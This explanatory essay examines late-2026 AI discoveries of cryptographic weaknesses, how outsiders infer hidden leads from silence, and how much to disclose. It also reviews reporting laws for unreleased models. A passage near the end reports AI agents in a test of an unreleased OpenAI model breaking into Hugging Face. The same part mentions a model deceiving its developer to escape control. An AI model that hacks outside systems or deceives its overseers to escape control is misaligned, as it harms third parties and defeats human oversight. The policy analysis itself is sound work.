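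Flyorov was right, and his inference was a good one because fission had been among the busiest subjects in physics and its best-known researchers had all stopped publishing at about the same time. Many physicists had moved to wartime radar work, but that was a poor explanation for so complete a silence. Stalin's government already had better evidence from spies in Britain, so it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter mattered. The story is remembered because he was right. Nobody keeps a list of silences that turned out to mean nothing, so we can't tell much from his success about how often such guesses fail.

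People noticed a similar gap in October 2026, after OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results produced by an internal model. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) repeats a remark, credited to a blog post by Scott Aaronson, that cryptography was missing from the company's 376 papers, though *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 results. Birch also repeats a claim that AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

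Birch then searched the published record and found no widely used cryptography that AI had broken. AI agents had helped set a factoring record in September, for an 896-bit number, but they did it by speeding up an existing method, and real RSA keys have 2,048 bits. He was not entirely reassured, and pointed out that a company whose AI could break an important protocol would have little reason to tell anyone.

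Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, agreed on 28 November that the gap was evidence of a secret, though not proof. He also gave a reason to doubt that the labs had one. Proving a theorem everybody already believes doesn't break encryption. An attack needs a new idea, and he thought finding one took more creativity than settling a conjecture.

The distinction is sound, but the October results don't fit it well. Aaronson highlighted faster methods for multiplying matrices and large whole numbers, which are new algorithms. Another result settled a question he had helped pose, with the opposite answer from the one most specialists expected. Anthropic's attack on HAWK had been public since July, so Cook also had an example of AI finding a new attack.

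A week after Cook wrote, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in online encryption, so the companies had been holding something back. The October gap still isn't good evidence, because they haven't said exactly when they made the discoveries. If OpenAI found its weaknesses after it released the papers, the gap had some other cause. The statement also doesn't settle Cook's narrower doubt about a way to break public-key cryptography, because it doesn't name an algorithm.

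### What silence is worth

The gap was probably not due to chance. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's results would ordinarily have been about cryptography, the probability that none of the 376 would be is 0.99^376, or about 2%.

But a company can deliberately leave a subject out of its publications without having discovered anything. It may review work on the subject for longer before releasing it, or it may avoid the subject. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Staff who follow that instruction will have nothing to publish on the subject, whatever the company already knows.

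Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let *A* mean that a company has a secret attack, and *S* that it publishes nothing about cryptography. Then

P(*A* given *S*) = P(*A*) P(*S* given *A*) / [P(*A*) P(*S* given *A*) + P(not *A*) P(*S* given not *A*)].

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a secret attack, and that a company with one would stay silent 95% of the time. How much the company's silence should change the outsider's 10% estimate depends on how often a company without an attack would also stay silent.

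| Chance of silence if there is no attack | Chance of an attack, given silence |
|---|---|
| 2% | 84% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10.5% |

Flyorov's case belongs near the top of the table, because physicists with nothing to hide would have kept publishing. A company that treats all its cryptographic work as sensitive belongs at the bottom, where silence raises the estimate by half a percentage point. Intelligence agencies belong there too. GCHQ said nothing about its discoveries in public-key cryptography, but it would also have said nothing if it had made none. This is one advantage of routine secrecy, since an agency that spoke up whenever it had nothing to hide would reveal that it had a secret each time it went quiet.

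An outsider who estimated 10.5% in October was not necessarily wrong, since things with a one-in-ten chance do happen, but he could reasonably have started higher. The papers OpenAI published showed that its model could solve hard problems in neighbouring subjects, which was better evidence than the absence of other papers. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, the release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers for a similar reason. If the outsider had started from 30%, the bottom row would be 31%, and nearly all of that would come from what the company had shown it could do.

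### Reading the NSA's behaviour

In August 2015 the NSA advised organisations that had not yet moved to its recommended algorithms, which relied mainly on elliptic curves, not to spend much on doing so and to prepare for post-quantum cryptography instead. The advice was odd because no post-quantum standards existed yet and the agency had promoted elliptic curves for two decades. It also dropped a 256-bit curve from its recommended list and kept a 384-bit one. Many people suspected that the agency knew something outsiders did not.

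One theory was that the NSA could break elliptic-curve cryptography. Koblitz and Menezes doubted it. Snowden's documents, as far as anyone had reported, contained no sign that the agency was ahead of outside researchers on the underlying problem. The agency also has to protect American users, and promoting a system it knew to be weak would have been reckless when Russian or Chinese mathematicians might find the same weakness. The second argument assumes others would catch up fairly soon, as they did with public-key cryptography but not with differential cryptanalysis.

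The missing 256-bit curve raised a more specific possibility, that the NSA had a faster attack on elliptic curves. The best general attack known in 2015 on a curve with about *n* points took roughly *n*^(1/2) steps, so a 256-bit curve gave 128 bits of security. If the NSA had a method that took only *n*^(1/3) steps, it would need a 384-bit curve for the same protection, and 384 bits is the size it kept. But Koblitz and Menezes also gave a less dramatic explanation, that ordinary attacks might be able to break the 256-bit curve within a few decades.

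Outsiders took the idea of a hidden lead seriously partly because of a precedent. In 1995 the NSA made a small, unexplained change to a hash function it had proposed two years earlier. About ten years later, outside researchers found a fast attack on the original version that didn't work on the changed one. The agency had probably found the attack first, but anyone who guessed this in 1995 would have waited a decade for the evidence.

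Others suspected that the NSA had planted weak curves in the standards in the 1990s. Koblitz and Menezes worked out how large the secret would have to be. The NSA had generated the curves by putting "seed" numbers through a one-way function, so it could get a weak curve only by trying seeds until one produced it. If one in 2^40 of the apparently sound curves were weak, the NSA would have needed about 2^48 tries, and there would be about 2^209 weak curves that no outsider had noticed in eighteen years. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later pointed out a method that needed a far smaller class of weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the difficulty, but calculated that this method would still have been beyond the agency's computers in 1997.

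Other theories were that the NSA could break RSA and wanted people to stay with it, that it wanted to rush everyone into flawed post-quantum standards, or that it hoped Russia and China would waste money on quantum computers. An NSA official told one company that the agency had mainly been thinking of government departments with small security budgets. Koblitz and Menezes found this unconvincing because the announcement addressed the general public. They gave more weight to a political explanation, that the NSA may have wanted a fresh start because few people would trust its advice on elliptic curves after the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal. The NSA had not consulted NIST, and the announcement surprised even the agency's own security researchers.

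The simplest explanation is that the agency believed the public forecast for quantum computers and knew how long it takes to replace encryption. That would have been reason enough to give the advice without any secret discovery. In 2015 the forecast that companies cited most often gave even odds of a practical quantum computer within 15 years, or by 2030. Koblitz and Menezes thought this was probably optimistic, but 2030 is now also the US government's deadline for federal systems, so the explanation looks more plausible now than it did then.

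The holder of a secret capability can also shape the evidence outsiders use to estimate it. In 1917 Britain decrypted a telegram in which Germany's foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to see it without the Germans learning that their code was broken so, as Birch recounts, they made the leak appear to come from the Mexican telegraph company. Anyone who judged British codebreaking by how the telegram appeared to have leaked would have underestimated it.

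### Leads that weren't there

Outsiders can also overestimate a lead. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged fears of a Soviet lead by boasting about missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, so the early figure was 20 to 50 times the revised one. The agencies had based the early figure on what Soviet factories could produce, but the Soviet leadership had chosen to build very few of its cumbersome first missile. Schneier made the same leap from capacity to possession when he assumed that every intelligence service had a DES machine, though such a machine was vastly cheaper than a missile force.

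Outsiders have also overestimated AI companies' computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Anyone can test what the released models can do, and the company needed less computing to reach that level than outsiders thought. If outsiders believe a model took three times as much computing as it did, and later learn how many chips a secretive company has, they will underestimate what it can train with them.

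The rumours of November 2026 began when Anthropic briefed a number of cryptographers on a new result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum standards. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) tells readers that he had specific information about this result and knew it was no imminent danger, but that he had also heard many rumours of worse things, "whose chain of custody I can't trace".

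On social media this became a claim that AI had broken RSA. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that Elon Musk said he had heard the rumour from a few people, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency then announced it was reviewing the claim. The agency was checking a claim already circulating, although its review sounded like confirmation.

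Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November. One described a quantum attack that would take far more than 2^1000 operations, and none broke RSA. The next day the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) called the RSA claims false in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The companies' statement on 5 December did not support the claims either. It named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The people spreading the rumour were right that AI companies were withholding something, but had no evidence for what they said it was.

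Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, an outsider named Michael DeBono uncovered the secret title by using two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. DeBono could check every guess immediately, which nobody could do with the claim about RSA.

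Without such a check, people tend to count how many sources agree. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees three reports, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 27 to 9, or 75%. If all three repeat the same anonymous post, the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25%.

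## Whether to disclose a hidden lead, and the December 2026 cryptography case

Outsiders have to guess at a hidden lead unless its owner chooses to disclose it. Anthropic and OpenAI faced that choice in late 2026, after their unreleased models found weaknesses in encryption that people already use. After consulting the US government, they disclosed that the weaknesses exist and how to avoid them, but not which algorithms have them or how an attack would work. Two days before the government's first announcement, Anthropic had published a separate set of cryptographic findings in full, and many readers thought the two were the same.

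### The lattice papers

The four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November concern lattices, regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice encryption relies on how hard it is to find the grid point nearest a given spot. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards work this way: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient than unstructured ones but may give an attacker something to exploit.

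One of the papers describes how a quantum computer could exploit it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, assessed the result the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the result matters because of how the computation needed for an attack grows as the lattice gets bigger.

A lattice of this kind has *k* blocks of size *n*. Cryptographers had expected the cost of attacks to grow roughly exponentially, as 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c*, so that doubling *n* doubles the exponent. With *k* fixed, the new attack takes about *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps. With logarithms to base 2, that equals

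2^(*c*(log *n*)²),

so going from *n* = 256 to *n* = 512 raises the exponent from 64*c* to 81*c*, or by about a quarter. Designers who tried to gain security this way would get much less of it than they expected.

The two standards, though, keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. At their present sizes, the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computing than the older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. CIRG called the scale "galactic". Martin reports that the other three papers support the security of lattice encryption. Anthropic found no better way for an ordinary computer to attack any mainstream version.

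Before publishing the results, Anthropic showed them to the US government and, on 16 November, to several of the panel's members. CIRG went public on 29 November, while rumours of a breakthrough were circulating (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). It lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego, and Matthew Green, who had earlier assessed Anthropic's attack on HAWK. The group offers advice on disclosing a break and communicating with the people it affects.

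In this case, it recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes built on different mathematics, and designing systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another.

According to Martin, ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, one of the companies that carry and protect much of the web. Although ML-KEM is so widely used, publishing the attack on it gave criminals and spies nothing to use for now, because nobody can run it. The papers gave researchers an early start on finding out whether the attack can be made to work with less computation, and CIRG expects some reduction.

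### The warning of 2 December

On the Wednesday, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the agency's instructions have six steps, starting with an inventory of where an organisation uses encryption.

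The NSA also told operators to remove several methods that many websites and software makers use but that it doesn't approve for these systems. It did not describe any of them as broken, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). For equipment that can't be upgraded yet, the agency suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap.

In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly supported the call to migrate, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning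 from the NSA "quite rare", according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

Under Mosca's inequality, a threat that isn't immediate can still call for immediate action if replacing the encryption takes years. This advice sounds contradictory, and readers had to work out for themselves why it wasn't. The headlines also gave conflicting impressions. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) opened with a government warning that AI was getting closer to cracking encryption, but its summary said experts saw no evidence that it had done so.

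The more damaging confusion was about which discovery the officials meant. Otto presented the NSA's push as a response to Anthropic's lattice papers, which were two days old and the only new findings anyone could read. Matishak and Martin thought the connection was unclear, because the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and had left the lattice standards in its guidance unchanged. A reader who made the connection would have concluded that the government wanted everyone to move quickly to standards that Anthropic had just called into question. Waiting would then have seemed sensible, although the NSA wanted people to hurry.

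NIST (2026) tried to reassure people on 3 December, saying it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also asked cryptographers, without naming an algorithm, to look again at how long the older encryption would remain adequate. The statement helped with the worry about lattices, but Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that it didn't seem to address the unpublished findings at all.

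### What the companies confirmed

Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up the confusion on Saturday 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic published. They confirmed that the government had meant their own discoveries and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| Question | Answer by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Does encryption now in use have new-found weaknesses? | Yes, in the underlying mathematics |
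| Who found them? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| When? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Which algorithms have them? | Withheld |
| How would an attack work? | Withheld |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| How urgent is the problem? | No immediate threat to the public, but everyone should migrate faster |
| What is the remedy? | The post-quantum standards |

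Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave a similar account. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

The two companies also moved their own migration forward. These are the main dates that American organisations are now working to.

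| Who | What | By |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must resist quantum computers | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | All their own systems, the critical ones sooner | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Digital signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |

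News reports disagree about when federal agencies must finish everything else. Otto puts the final deadline at 2030. Matishak and Martin report that the executive order leaves the final deadline at 2035 and sets earlier ones only for the most valuable and highest-impact systems. If they are right, some government systems could use the older encryption for another nine years. NIST plans to retire it on a faster timetable, according to Soghoian.

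Only the Anthropic and OpenAI dates were set by people known to have seen the unpublished findings and changed their plans afterwards. They had expected to take several more years but gave themselves less than seven months. Rushing a migration costs money, so the change is stronger evidence of concern than the wording of the statement. It doesn't measure how close an attack is, because other factors could also explain the short deadline. Both companies are young and have fewer old machines to replace than a bank or a ministry, foreign spies have unusual reasons to target them, and it would have been hard for them to urge everyone else to hurry without hurrying themselves.

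### The argument for withholding

A case for keeping the details secret needs four claims: publishing the details would help attackers, few others have the finding, defenders can protect themselves without the details, and whoever holds the finding will use the delay to get people protected. A spy agency that wanted to keep a weakness for its own use could make the first two claims just as sincerely, so withholding counts as defence only if the last two are also true.

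Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on the kind of knowledge. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe list four considerations: whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a fix exists, and how easily the fix can spread. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the maker can write a fix and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, where there may be no fix to send.

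A weakness in widely used encryption falls somewhere in between. The fix already exists, but installing it everywhere takes years, and meanwhile anyone who has read the attack method can try it.

The trade-off is easy to put in symbols. Suppose defenders need *m* years to replace the weak encryption if the finding stays secret, and *d* years less if they know the details. Attackers would have a working attack of their own after *r* years, and *a* years sooner if someone published the method. The period in which attackers can break encryption that is still in use is then

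*m* − *r* if the finding stays secret, and

(*m* − *d*) − (*r* − *a*) if somebody publishes it.

Publishing shortens this period only if it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers (*d* > *a*). Suppose, using invented figures, that *m* is five years, *d* is one year, and turning a published method into a working attack takes half a year. If attackers would have needed three years on their own, secrecy leaves defenders exposed for two years and publication for three and a half. If attackers would have needed only one year, secrecy leaves defenders exposed for four years and publication still for three and a half, so publishing is slightly better.

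The formula leaves out the number of attackers. If one foreign agency works out a finding for itself, that agency's targets are in danger, but publishing the finding makes it available to every criminal who can follow the paper. This is a reason to lean towards secrecy even when *d* and *a* are about equal.

On the other hand, the official assurances that the discoveries present no immediate and widespread threat weaken the claim that publishing the details would do great harm soon. Opponents of publication can reply that the details would still give attackers a better starting point, and that other people improve published attacks. Others could also improve the lattice attack, which Anthropic did publish, but that attack is very far from usable. Outsiders don't know how far the unpublished weaknesses are from a usable attack, because the companies have given no figure for the resources one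 would require.

### Who else might have it

Going by the companies' own statement, the finding is unlikely to stay within a small group for long. Researchers at two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other. The companies also wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is both a reason for defenders to hurry and a reason to expect that secrecy won't last.

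They didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and either answer would be worrying. If they had, it looks like any sufficiently good model will find them. If they found different ones, a third company might find yet another that nobody is guarding.

The coincidence might still make the danger look greater than it is. The two companies train similar models, compete for the same researchers and test for the same abilities at about the same time, so each is more likely to make a discovery at the same time as the other than at the same time as a laboratory that is a year behind. Anthropic expected others to match its Mythos models within a year, but the models behind the new findings are unreleased, and no public evidence shows whether an older model could have produced them. If the next competitors need about a year, *r* is about one, and most large organisations can't replace their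 encryption in that time.

Announcing that a weakness exists may shorten the time before others find it. A team that doesn't know whether an attack is possible will divide its effort among many problems and give up on most of them, but it can justify a much longer search once it knows that two companies have succeeded. Guidance on how to defend against the weakness also reveals information about it. Soghoian describes how a well-known programmer tried to infer the withheld discovery from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out. Whether or not he was right, foreign agencies can read the same guidance.

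An intelligence agency may also have known about the weaknesses for years. Soghoian asks who found them first, and concedes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA did. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is the closest thing to an official answer. But this is weak evidence, because his centre is part of GCHQ, which probably wouldn't have told a newspaper if it had been using the weaknesses to read other people's messages since the 1990s.

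### Acting without the details

Defenders are unusually well placed to act on a vague warning here. The post-quantum standards are finished, they rely on different mathematics from the weak algorithms, and many organisations had planned to adopt them anyway. A company that can replace all its older public-key encryption doesn't need to know which part of it is weak.

Few companies can replace everything at once, so the order matters. Suppose a firm has 100 systems to convert, ten of which use a weakened algorithm, and can convert one a week. If it knows which ten, it can convert them first and finish them in ten weeks. If it works in random order, it will on average finish the last of the ten in week 92. A real firm would start with its most sensitive systems, which would help, and knowing the algorithm's name would make little difference if most of the 100 systems used it. But the example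 suggests that *d*, the time the details would save, could be large for the systems at risk.

It would also help defenders to know which kind of method an attacker can break. An attacker who can break a method for agreeing on keys can read old messages he has stored, so each week of delay adds to the damage. Breaking only a signature method would let him forge new messages but not decrypt old ones. Without this information, an organisation that can fix only one of the two this year has to guess which is more urgent.

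Soghoian worries most about panic. Without solid information, he argues, organisations may attempt something like the year 2000 upgrade without the years of planning and testing, and a rushed change can take important systems offline. Respected people in the field reacted very differently. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote "Do not ignore this" and "it's a big deal" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). In Soghoian's summary, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

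People also have to trust whoever issues a warning without details, and the NSA is trusted less than most. Soghoian calls it a generally mistrusted agency that much of the field regards as a malicious actor. Its secrecy over DES caused years of mistaken suspicion, and Dual_EC_DRBG later gave critics better grounds for suspicion. This time, the support of eight large companies probably mattered more than the NSA's word. The remedy probably did too, because NIST's post-quantum standards are public and anyone can try to break them.

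### How the holders use the time

So far the record is mostly good. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The public heard within months, far sooner than the NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue.

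Outsiders can't fully judge how well the companies used the time between finding a weakness and warning the public, because the companies have withheld the dates of discovery. A month would look quick, but eight months would need explaining. The companies do have a reason to keep the dates secret, since a rival might learn from them which generation of models was good enough to find the weakness.

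The NSA's part is harder to assess, because the agency both protects American systems and reads foreign ones. When it publicly called for migration, it gave up some potential access to foreign systems, since other governments can follow the same advice. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptographic research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at findings among the proposals. With a first look, the NSA would know about a weakness before most of the people relying on the encryption, and could use it in the meantime.

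Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at the agency's request. Faisal (2026), relaying Reuters' unnamed sources, reports in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's largely stopped in November. The pause is in tension with the statement of 5 December, in which Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing their models on cryptography as best practice because it gives defenders time to act. If the pause continues, defenders will spend the next months moving to new algorithms without tests from the companies best equipped to run them.

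Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Turing Award winner, supports "responsible disclosure" of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess them and put protections in place (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Fortune). She objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found that industry figures and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

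Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement. She supports them on testing and on withholding details while people prepare, but her reason for withholding them no longer applies once people have had the time they need. It therefore doesn't support keeping details secret with no plan to release them.

CIRG asked AI companies for information that sounds easier to give, including what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each. A list of failed attacks shows attackers where not to look and helps defenders choose what to adopt. For encryption already in use, however, a complete list of the algorithms that survived would reveal the ones that didn't. This problem doesn't arise for the post-quantum candidates, and defenders need the information most for those because they are moving to them.

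### Ways to reveal part of a finding

Between telling everyone everything and telling nobody anything there are several intermediate choices, and a holder can combine them.

| Form | What most defenders learn | What attackers learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything | Everything | The lattice papers |
| Existence only | That they should migrate | That there is something to find | The statements of 2 and 5 December |
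| Selected defenders first | Nothing yet | Nothing, unless someone leaks | Cloudflare's briefing |
| Delayed release | Everything, later | Everything, later | HAWK, published weeks after its designers heard |
| Proof without the method | That the claim is true | That the claim is true | A Google estimate, described below |

Full publication is easiest to justify when nobody can use the result, as with the lattice attack, or when the target isn't in use, as with HAWK. It also lets independent researchers find mistakes and look for improvements. Fully publishing a usable attack on something that will take years to replace is the most dangerous choice, unless attackers already have the method.

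Announcing only that a weakness existed prompted large companies to act within days, but much of the trouble it caused was avoidable. On Saturday, three days after the warning, the companies cleared up the confusion with two sentences saying that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect the new standards. Those sentences gave attackers little they couldn't already guess from the government's advice. If the companies had published them with the warning on Wednesday, nobody would have had reason to think that the government was recommending encryption it knew to be weak.

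Briefing selected defenders first works best when one of them protects many others. A change at Cloudflare can help every website behind it, much as a fix from Microsoft reached people with no access to Project Glasswing. But selective briefing makes it harder for everyone else to understand the situation. According to Soghoian, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk being cut off from further information if they speak, so the people best able to correct a false rumour can't do so. Each extra person briefed also makes a leak more likely, and a briefing that leads to a public message like Prince's reveals that the lead exists anyway.

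Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and then allowed to talk publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. The release of the lattice papers shows roughly how this could work. Anthropic gave CIRG's members the results two weeks early, and on publication day the members could tell people how worried to be. If a finding's details had to stay secret, such a panel could still publish a judgement on how urgent the finding is and whether the recommended remedy deals with it. Readers would have to trust the panel, but that is easier when its members are well-known academics with no intelligence targets to protect.

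A delayed release needs a date or a condition. Software makers usually get weeks or months to fix a flaw before its finder publishes, and the deadline pushes the maker to fix it and commits the finder to publishing. Replacing encryption takes too long for such a short deadline, but the holder could promise to publish when, for example, NIST has retired the weak algorithm or a stated share of web traffic has moved to the new standards. The companies' statement contains no such promise, so outsiders can't tell whether they will ever publish.

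The holder can easily make a later account of the delay more credible by publishing a hash of the full write-up today, with a long random number added so that nobody can guess the contents the way an outsider guessed the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. When the write-up appears, anyone can check that it existed on the day the hash was published. The hash reveals nothing about the method, but it also doesn't show that the finding is correct, since an incorrect write-up can be hashed in the same way.

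A holder can show that an attack works without explaining it by carrying it out on a target that somebody else chose. For example, an outsider makes up a key, and the holder returns the secret half. This works only if the holder has enough computing power to run the attack. Otherwise, cryptographers can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser helped invent the technique in the 1980s.

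In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers published a lower estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a common form of elliptic-curve encryption. They didn't want to publish the quantum circuits behind it, so they released a zero-knowledge proof that they had circuits of the stated size. This let defenders update their plans without giving attackers the circuits, and it partly answers Aaronson's fear that such estimates would one day disappear from public view.

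The method suited Google's finding better than it would suit the December findings. Everyone already knew that a large enough quantum computer could break elliptic curves, so the proof changed only the estimate of how large. Because a proof has to state what it proves, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to name the algorithm or prove something vaguer, such as that at least one algorithm on a list has a weakness. Either proof would convince people who doubt that the discovery is real, but it would also convince a rival laboratory that was still deciding whether the search was worth the computing time.

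## Rules for telling governments, evaluators and the public

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials about their cryptographic findings in 2026, but they largely decided for themselves whom else to tell. Several laws and agreements now require or encourage developers to report on models they have not released. These rules differ in who receives the report, which models it covers, how soon it arrives and whether anyone can check it.

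### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. If only staff use the model, the developer does not have to publish a report, but it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

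New York's RAISE Act has much the same structure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The details here come from the amending bill as introduced in January, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice that sets out how to meet the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares all three.

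| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears about internal models | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU regulators |
| What they receive | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | A general safety framework, with detailed reports only for models on the market |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Detailed reports need updating after a material change |
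| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Duty applies throughout a model's life |
| Independent check | None | None | None, though regulators can request more documents |

The public can't see the summaries, because both states exempt them from their open-records laws. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's law lets officials share incident reports and staff disclosures this way but doesn't mention the summaries. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

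Some important models may fall below the size threshold. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The state laws also count later fine-tuning, and Kaplan may have counted differently. But a model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" under either law, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition.

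The definition of an incident is narrow too. In both states it generally means a death, an injury, or a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially raises the risk of such a disaster. In 2026, AI agents in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

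Even a summary filed on time may arrive too late. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If a developer files every 91 days, regardless of when it starts using a new model, there is a 46% chance that a filing date falls within a given 42-day period. More often than not, officials would first hear about such a model from the news. Quarterly filing works much better for a lead that lasts a year.

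The summaries also concern risk rather than ability, so a developer could truthfully report that staff use of a model poses little catastrophic risk without mentioning that the model finds software flaws ten times faster than any public one. These laws are poorly suited to the December cryptographic discoveries, because finding a weakness injures nobody and isn't an attack. SB 53 doesn't appear to require a developer to warn the people who rely on the encryption.

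These laws are still changing. Illinois has also enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Three gaps and a circular problem

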